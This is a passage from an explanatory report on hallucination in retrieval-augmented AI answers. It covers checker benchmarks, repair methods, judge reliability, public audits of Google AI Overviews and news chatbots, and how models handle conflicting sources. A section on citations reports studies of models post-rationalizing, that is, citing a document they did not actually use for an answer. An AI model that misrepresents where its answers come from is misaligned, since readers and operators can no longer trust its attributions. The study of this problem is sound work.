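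Some errors are subtle. According to one source passage, 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. Both numbers are in the passage, so a check that only looked for matching numbers would have missed the error. Details with no basis in the source were much more common than contradictions. The annotators also marked unsupported statements that might be true, which matches the definition of hallucination used for the council's paper permit.

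Hallucinations appeared in 29.1% of the answers to questions and 68.6% of the business descriptions. Current models may hallucinate at quite different rates, but the collection is still useful for comparing checkers, and many studies use its test set of 2,700 answers.

The original annotators missed many hallucinations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report that the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865 when other researchers annotated 408 of the answers again. They then used a language model to flag 1,546 answers across the whole test portion where its judgment differed from the original labels, and two authors reviewed each one. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original ones. Because the review covered only answers that a language model had flagged, it may favour checkers that are themselves language models. But some of the "false positives" that studies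 report on the original labels must be real errors that the annotators overlooked.

### Four families of checker

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text implies another. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to look for unsupported statements. A token-level detector labels each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, so it can highlight the unsupported words. A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text.

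*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested all four checkers on the 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the checker flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a checker rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

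| Checker | Family | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Entailment classifier | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, on older hardware |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | LLM judge | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | Token-level detector | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe with Qwen2.5 3B | Probe | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe with Qwen2.5 14B | Probe | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
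| 14B probe and LettuceDetect-large, weighted average | Combination | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

The comparison in the table puts MiniCheck and the judge, the first two rows, at a disadvantage because only LettuceDetect and the probes were trained on other RAGTruth answers labeled by the same annotators. The judge was also a small model with a single untuned prompt. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing with the same prompt, and the team treats its judge results as a lower bound.

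Stronger judges have a mixed record. In 2024, Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of hallucinated answers, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. A much smaller Llama-2-13B trained on their data reached an F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain LLM judge is now competitive with trained detectors on such tests, though all of them could still improve considerably.

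An operator can also improve an LLM judge by having it check an answer claim by claim, which helps most when the system needs to know what to fix. RT4CHART works this way. On the relabelled RAGTruth answers, it reached an F1 of 0.845, while LettuceDetect reached 0.681 and caught only 54.5% of hallucinated answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also asked RT4CHART's underlying model, GPT-4o mini, to pick out the unsupported words in one go. On the 408 answers, its overlap with the human markings was an F1 of 0.081, against 0.404 for the full procedure. The gap was much smaller for deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination (0.727 against 0.776).

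### Reading a model's internal activity

Most earlier probes used the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They stopped working when the operator changed models, and they could not be used with a commercial model whose internals are secret. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid both problems with a second model, the observer, which processes the retrieved text, the question and the finished answer but writes nothing. Software takes the observer's activations at a layer near the middle, averages them over the answer's tokens and compresses the result into a list of 512 numbers, x. The probe then computes

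P(unsupported) = σ(w · x + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w and b come from 15,090 labelled answers.

The same four observers did much worse when the team simply asked them whether the answer contained anything unsupported, with AUROC at least 0.166 lower for each. Evidently, a model's activations can contain information about whether an answer is supported even when its reply does not reflect it, although better prompts might narrow the gap. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) used a similar design a few months earlier and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on RAGTruth.

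A probe of this kind gives one score for the whole answer, so the council would learn that something was wrong but not that the error was the five working days. It also needs a threshold that suits the service. On answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only about 10% of which contained hallucinations, the 14B probe's F1 at the standard threshold fell to about 0.40. The combined checker's headline AUROC of 0.924 is also somewhat inflated, because it pools answers from strong and weak models and so gives a checker some credit just for telling the two apart. When AUROC is calculated separately for each of the six models, the average is 0.896.

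An operator that runs its own open model can save time by using the model's activations to check answers. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) measures how far an answer's activations lie from a numerical summary of the retrieved text and flags the answer if the distance is too large. On medical questions, this took 0.77 milliseconds and reached an AUROC of 0.942, while a GPT-4o judge took about 5.3 seconds and reached 0.948.

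Those results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the team created the hallucinated cases by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicted it. Artificial errors can be far easier to detect than natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on hallucinations that a language model wrote on request, but only 66% to 69% on natural ones. When Yu, Xing and Han used documents that partly supported the answer, which is closer to the council's situation, AUROC on multi-step questions fell to 0.82 for one model.

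### Delete, replace or rewrite?

Mulakkayala and colleagues, at Leiden University, followed answers from the first flag to the repair. Their detector, a Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth, flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers as containing hallucinations. Annotators had marked hallucinations in 740 of these, which gives a precision of 80.8%. The detector missed another 203 hallucinated answers, so its recall was 78.5%. These results come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output.

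The detector's precision would be lower in a service with fewer hallucinated answers. It flagged 10% of the clean answers. If that rate and its recall held in a service where one answer in ten was hallucinated, the detector would flag about 79 hallucinated answers and 90 clean ones per 1,000, a precision of 47%.

The team split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims and scored each with a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, which gave 3,014 of them a support score below 0.5. The researchers could trace 6,921 claims back to wording in the original answer and compare the model's verdicts with the human markings. The model flagged 2,584 of these claims, of which 1,035 overlapped with words that annotators had marked. Its recall was 0.858, but its precision was only 0.401, so annotators had not marked about three in five of the claims it flagged. A different threshold would not have solved this. At 0.1,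 where only the least supported claims fail, precision rose only to 0.464 and recall fell to 0.789.

The team then compared three repairs. The first deleted every claim that failed the support check. The second tried to replace the claim with the most similar piece of source text, and the third had a language model rewrite it. Before accepting a replacement or a rewrite, the system checked that it introduced no numbers, dates or names missing from the source, and scored it again for support. If a rewrite was rejected, the system tried source text instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

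One summary contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts, including the supported one. Substitution gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting gave "She could face 15 years in prison". Deletion looks worse here partly because the splitter had left two facts in one claim. If the splitter had separated them, deletion could have removed only the date.

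Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination:

| | Untouched | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | About 75% | 80.1% |
| Hallucinated, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

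All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion left the fewest hallucinated answers and the least text, and rewriting left the most of both. A system could get a perfect hallucination score by deleting everything, so a low score alone doesn't make deletion the best repair. The text that remains isn't always worth having, either. In a restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the classy ambiance with a line from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", and this counted as text kept. Nobody tested which version readers would find more useful.

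The system also edited 147 (83.5%) of the 176 answers that the detector had flagged but people had marked clean. The other 1,581 clean answers never reached the repair stage, so the system edited about 8% of all clean answers in the test. On average, deletion removed a quarter of the text in the 176 flagged clean answers. Given how much the RAGTruth annotators missed, some of those edits probably removed real hallucinations, but the study cannot show how many.

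The council could decide case by case whether to delete or replace an unsupported claim. No retrieved passage gives a processing time, so the only honest fix is to delete the claim of five working days. If the assistant had misquoted the refund rule, replacing the error would be better, because the correct rule is on the page.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

The Leiden judges ranked the repairs in the same order but differed widely on the size of their effects. Deleting claims chosen by a verifier cut the share of hallucinated answers by 39.2 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4.3 points according to Gemma. Qwen is from the same model family as the verifier, so the two may miss the same errors, which could have inflated Qwen's figure.

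Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when judges flag nearly everything. Gemma flagged 99.2% of the untouched answers and Qwen 93.6%, so they would agree on about 93% of them even if they flagged answers at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.072 to 0.481 across all versions of the answers. Kappa between each judge and the human labels on the unmodified answers was 0.317 for Qwen, 0.203 for Llama and 0.029 for Gemma.

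Of the 176 answers that people had marked clean, Qwen passed 25.6%, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. These answers were probably harder than most because they had already triggered the detector, and some of the labels were wrong. But a judge that flags almost every answer is of little use regardless of the labels.

Newer judges tend to do better. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two human annotators, who each checked a separate sample of about 100 claims. The models agreed with the first annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the second on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences,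 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%.

A judge can also match people on average while differing on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared groundedness scores from GPT-5.4 and human raters, on a scale of 0 to 2, for an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. The averages were almost identical, at 1.667 for the model and 1.632 for the people, but agreement on individual answers was weaker, with a kappa of only 0.40. An operator could reasonably use such a judge to track the service from month to month, but using it to decide whether to withhold a particular answer would be much riskier.

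People can judge groundedness quite consistently. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 answers had a correlation of 0.96. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a different set of 80 answers, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.38. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built a test set from chains of reasoning on which three LLM judges had disagreed. Trained annotators who labelled the individual steps still reached a kappa of 0.82.

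Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of judge can affect a published score. Let g be the true groundedness, r the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then

measured groundedness = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − r)

Suppose that documents support 90% of an assistant's claims and the judge catches 90% of the unsupported ones. If the judge also wrongly flags 20% of supported claims, the measured score is 73%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the score for the same answers is 86.5%. Scores from different judges, or from the same judge with different prompts, are therefore not comparable. An operator can have people label a few hundred claims to estimate how often the judge catches unsupported claims and how often it wrongly flags supported ones, and then correct the score.

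### A correct link to a page the model did not use

All of these checks compare an answer with the documents, but they do not show whether the model took the answer from them. Wallat and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" Almost any model can answer "Berlin" from its training. If it then finds and cites a retrieved document that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct because the document supports the claim, even though the model did not get the answer from that document.

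Some researchers call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. Attaching a source to an answer the model already had is post-rationalization. Readers can't detect this by following the link, because a faithful citation would look the same.

Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for RAG, relied on the content of the documents it cited. They had it answer questions with citations, then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different document and asked again. A model that relied on the content of its sources should not cite a document just because that phrase was added. Command R+ cited the altered document for the statement 57% of the time when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random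 document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted phrase:

effect = P(cites the document with the phrase) − P(cites it without the phrase)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

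The effect was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on RAGTruth questions. These figures are much lower than 57%, but the two studies used different models and counted differently. Wallat and colleagues excluded cases where the original statement did not reappear in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan included them.

In one version of the test, the phrase went into a document that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that document somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase and 100% of the time without it. The control was essential here because, without it, the 79% to 90% rate could be mistaken for an effect of the phrase.

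Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful in its citations than the original. The experiment was only large enough to detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so smaller improvements are possible.

A correct link may be good enough for a resident who only wants to know the refund rule. The council has more reason to care whether the model took the rule from the linked page, because it relies on changing the page to change the assistant's answers. Wallat and colleagues suggest testing this by altering the relevant fact in the cited document. The model should then change its answer or draw on other evidence. Council staff could change the charge to £12 in a test copy of the refund page and ask the question again. If the assistant still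 answers £10 and links to the page, it is not using the page's figure, and correcting the page alone won't correct the answer.

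## How accurate are source-based answers in public use?

Outsiders can run a support check on any service that shows its links. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results of some Google searches, are probably the most widely seen example. Google says they reach more than 2 billion people. A Gemini model writes each summary from pages that Google's search system retrieves, so this is a RAG system with the public web as its corpus.

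### Checking 98,020 claims

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 Google searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They took the queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches in the United States, so just over half were about sports, and entered each one in a fresh browser with no search history. An AI Overview appeared in 13.7% of searches. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for other queries.

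The team saved each overview and the pages it linked to, typically about eight. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the overviews into claims, leaving out opinions and advice. This produced 98,020 claims, or about 13 per overview. The same model compared each claim with the text of the pages cited in that overview and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
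|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (the pages give last year's end time and the usual length) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
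| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS (the pages name other sellers) | 7.0% |

The team counted the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 11.0%. "Omitted" means that the answer includes something missing from the cited pages.

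Omissions were about 2.6 times as common as contradictions. Unsupported details also outnumbered contradictions in the RAGTruth answers. A likely explanation is that the model has a relevant page but adds details from its training or from pages it does not cite. Nobody outside Google can confirm this, because Google does not publish the text the model receives.

Two people checked the software's work on a sample of 100 overviews. They found faults in 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims, and another 273 facts that the software had missed, about one in six. The 11.0% therefore covers most but not all of what the overviews contained. The checkers also reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two were too favorable. They found no mistakes in the three labels that count as unsupported, but with only 20 verdicts per label, the true error rate for each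 could still be up to about 14%.

Part of the 11.0% arose because the software could not read posts on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, so claims from those posts would look unsupported even if the posts supported them. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one page on a site where users post their own material. If those pages supported all these claims, which is unlikely, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, mainly because weather forecast pages had changed by the time the software read them.

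### Reliable sources do not guarantee faithful answers

Xu and colleagues also examined whether Google cites credible sites in its overviews. They used a credibility score that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for sites in the ordinary results for the same searches. The cited sites also scored higher on two other rating-based measures, but these draw on some of the same ratings. A measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no significant difference.

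Of the sites cited in Google's AI overviews, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google describes the overviews as backed by top web results. These sites were slightly more credible than the ones that did appear. A publisher that ranks first for a search can't assume that the overview uses its page.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of cited sources was largely independent of whether they supported the claims. Sports overviews, for example, cited slightly more credible sites on average than health overviews (0.748 against 0.737), but the cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims and only about the average share of sports claims. The council's assistant also invented a processing time despite having an official refund page as a source. Operators who restrict the corpus to trusted documents will therefore also need to check that the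 documents support the answers.

### Correct answers that readers cannot verify

The team did not test whether the claims were true. Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building AI models, tested accuracy at the request of The New York Times. It ran searches with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions and their answers. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's checker judged whether the cited text supported every claim.

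The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was handling the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%. In February, 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

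Two of the errors show that a system can fail whether or not it retrieves good sources. Google's overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The retrieved material was poor. One of the three links led to a Facebook post that did not give the date, another to a travel blog that was inexact, and the third to a Wikipedia page that had both years. Better retrieval would not have prevented the second error. When asked what year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's own list of inductees, which includes him.

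The article also estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate produces that many only if every search brings up an overview. If overviews appeared in 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found, the total would be about 7 million. This lower figure still assumes that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions, and many are much easier.

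### How 91% and 11.0% can both be right

The 91% is the share of overviews that answered the question correctly, while the 11.0% is the share of individual claims that the cited pages did not support. As in the parking permit answer, a claim can be true even if the cited pages don't support it, or false even if they do.

Results also depend on whether researchers count claims or answers. When an overview contains 13 claims, even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, which looks similar to Oumi's result.

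| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Evidence checked | Text of the cited pages | Only the fragments of text that the links point to |
| Claims with support | 89% | 67% |
| Overviews with support for every claim | 41.9% | 39%, counting only those that were also correct |
| Overviews with a correct main answer | Not tested | 91% |

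Most of the remaining gap between 89% and 67% of claims may come from the evidence used to check them. Many of Google's links jump to a particular sentence on a page, and Oumi compared the claims only with such fragments, so a claim supported two paragraphs further down would fail. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used more of the page. Oumi's narrower test is closer to what a reader sees after clicking and looking at the highlighted sentence, but the broader test is fairer to the model. The questions also differ. There may be few good pages about an obscure fact, while a trending story usually has plenty.

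Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's test had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google prefers a smaller version of SimpleQA that its own staff have corrected. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by about 3%, which suggests that the wrong answers matter little. This reply doesn't address the complaint about realistic searches, which is the stronger of Google's two points. Trending searches are more realistic, although they leave out most of the rare, personal questions that people type into Google.

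Oumi also had an interest in the outcome, since the test advertised its checker. It reports checking that model by hand on just 25 accurate overviews. Its 91% figure is easier to trust than its figures for support, because comparing an answer with a known date or name is easy for a judge.

Retrieval probably helps a good deal. The New York Times article notes that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests, and that Google says AI Overviews do better than the model alone.

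### Tools for lawyers

Some companies that sell RAG systems to lawyers have advertised that their products avoid hallucinations or give "hallucination-free" citations because they retrieve real cases and statutes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

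The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. This is broader than the usual definition for RAG, and it would include the council's £10 charge. The broader definition suits legal work because a court decision can deal with the right point but no longer be good law if a higher court has overruled it. A lawyer who relies on such a decision is in trouble even if the tool quotes it accurately. The researchers tested the tools in 2024, so the percentages don't show how well current versions perform.

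### Questions about the news

News is a hard test for retrieval because facts keep changing and several outlets often publish the same story. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

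Even so, the tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations. Identifying an article from a paragraph is a narrower task than answering a question about the news, and few readers need to do it. It tests attribution well, but a tool could fail it and still summarise the news correctly.

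Later in 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a joint project in which journalists graded full answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 responses, which were in 14 languages. Significant sourcing problems, which include missing links and links that do not support the text, were the most common and affected 31% of responses. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and missing context 14%.

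The 45% figure includes all significant problems, such as poor sourcing, so 20% is a better estimate of the share of answers with false information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

The wording of the questions may have made the answers less accurate, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible". When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Without that instruction, Gemini might have used a serious report.

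The rate of significant problems varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of responses about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that changed as rescuers worked. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since that test.

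More recent results vary with the questions. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI counted any factual error, and the 36% covers only elections, so the figure does not show that chatbots had become worse since the EBU found significant inaccuracies in 20% of responses. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test with 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Its main verdict was that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

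### Answers that change from day to day

All of these percentages come from answers that a system gave once, and the same question can get a different answer on another day. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for many searches that trended on more than one day. When both searches for the same query produced an overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs. On average, only about 16% of the pages cited in either overview appeared in both.

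When the sources change between two searches, the model draws on different material, and a reader who returns to check an answer will probably find different links under it. The wording of an answer can change without the facts changing, though, and a trending story may have developed between the two searches.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to see whether the content of their answers changed. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers for accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on democratic issues.

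Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the sensitive topics. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. They repeatedly presented old figures and policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations. Someone who relied on such an answer could lose a benefit, even if a genuine government page supports every word of it. The council's assistant could make the same mistake by giving a resident the parking rules of a neighbouring town.

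Chatbots' answers do not always reflect published corrections. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that multiple models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after the charity published articles about them.

Because answers can vary, an operator should test each question more than once. Suppose the council's assistant answers the refund question correctly 90% of the time. A tester who asks it once will probably see no error, but one who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided that the errors are independent. The operator should spread the attempts over several days if the corpus or the model changes often.

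### Compared with what?

None of these tests measures how often people would get the same questions wrong, which is a serious gap for deciding whether someone should use an AI answer. Without an overview, a person would skim a few search results and may land on the Wikipedia page with two dates for the Bob Marley museum and pick the wrong one. Journalists and council staff make mistakes too. If somebody split newspaper articles into claims and checked each one against the sources the reporter named, some would fail, and that share could be higher or lower than 11%.

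The lack of a comparison with human writers matters less when judging a company's claim about its own system. Google has written that its overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on retrieved pages. Xu and colleagues could test that by opening the pages, since a link that does not support the sentence beside it is faulty however well a human would have done.

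In a fair comparison, people would answer the same questions with the same search engine and a realistic time limit, and graders would not know which answers came from a machine. The council could arrange this quite easily because its telephone staff already answer questions about parking permits. It could grade a few hundred of their replies and a few hundred of the assistant's against the current price list, and check whether any staff also quote £10.

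## What happens when the retrieved documents are false, hostile or confidential?

Correcting the council's refund page will not help if last year's leaflet is still online, because the assistant can quote £10 from the leaflet and link to it. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a similar real case, which staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade found in Google's AI Overviews. In response to a search for the cost of setting up a charity, the overview gave £13 online or £40 by post. Since February 1, 2026, incorporating a company has cost £100 online or £124 by post, and the main government page had the right fees. Google's system had instead used an unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned charities.

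A support check would pass those fees, and ranking official sources higher would not help, since both pages were official.

To fix the problem, the department removed old pages. Its staff looked for guidance that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time, and found 150 such pages. Few people saw these pages, but search software could still find them. The staff redirected the pages instead of adding a warning banner, because people in earlier user research had skipped over banners. There is little evidence so far that the clean-up improves AI answers. The team has published only one before-and-after example, a Copilot answer about holiday lets that became more accurate after the department published a new overview page.

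Some pages contain false claims because their writers believe them. For a week in January 2026, researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, collected first-page Google results for searches about two conspiracy theories: that aircraft trails are a secret weather programme ("chemtrails"), and that "15-minute cities", a model of urban planning, are a plot to monitor and control residents. Some queries were neutral, while others used believers' wording, such as "15 minute city segregation".

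Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) report in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that most overviews for the loaded queries rejected the theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5% of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. According to one, critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". That sentence could pass a support check, because critics do make the argument.

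Google replied that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That describes the problem well, because a loaded question tends to retrieve loaded pages. The ordinary results also included videos and posts that promoted the theories, so the model was not the only cause. The 12.5% figure comes from only two topics and one week of data, so it is not an estimate for conspiracy theories in general.

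### When sources disagree

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a classification that sorts disagreements between retrieved documents into complementary information, differing opinions, outdated facts and misinformation. An answer can include two rules that complement each other, but if two documents give different charges because one is out of date, it can include only the current charge.

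Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between contradictory sources. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, place or product that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and asked for that fact. Because everything was fictional, the models could not use anything they had learned in training. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured

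preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model picks the fact in table A. If P(A) rises from 50% to 70% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference is 20 percentage points.

Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Repetition could reverse this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice against one government table, the preference shifted towards the user by 30 points on average, and all 13 models favoured the user. Two copies from different users shifted it by 34 points, but a single table naming both users shifted it by only 6. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. Several old council pages listing the £10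 charge could therefore outweigh one current page listing £15.

The models also rarely declined to answer. When sources were named and "Can't be answered" was a third option, only one of the 13 models gave it more than half of the probability. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. Additional training worked better. Together with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79.2%.

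These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. Some evidence suggests the problem persists, though. *ConflictScore* (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini and two other models write short reports from contradictory passages, and the models often committed to one side. Telling them to be balanced helped only modestly.

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), researchers told each model that it had previously given a certain answer, then showed it a document that contradicted that answer. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and Claude 94.2%. When the prompt favoured the model's own knowledge, Gemini followed the document only 11.8% of the time, so the operator's wording can matter more than the choice of model.

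However, models do not always defer to documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet accurately reported only 66.7% of official-sounding documents whose claims conflicted with its training. When it reasoned first, the figure was 10.3%, partly because it often treated the documents as parodies or thought experiments. Scepticism about false documents can be useful, but when the model reasoned, it accurately reported only 42.4% of documents whose claims were correct, some of which were counterintuitive.

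Slightly wrong numbers mislead models far more reliably than implausible ones, according to earlier research cited in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A £10 charge, for example, looks plausible even when it is wrong. The paper proposes a separate check for conflicts between documents, with a person deciding which document is right. This is practical for a council, whose staff can look up the charge once and correct every page, but a web search service would have far too many conflicts for people to resolve. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) instead turns unresolved disagreement into a measure of uncertainty, which a system could use to decide when to give both figures or decline to answer.

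### Defending against planted text

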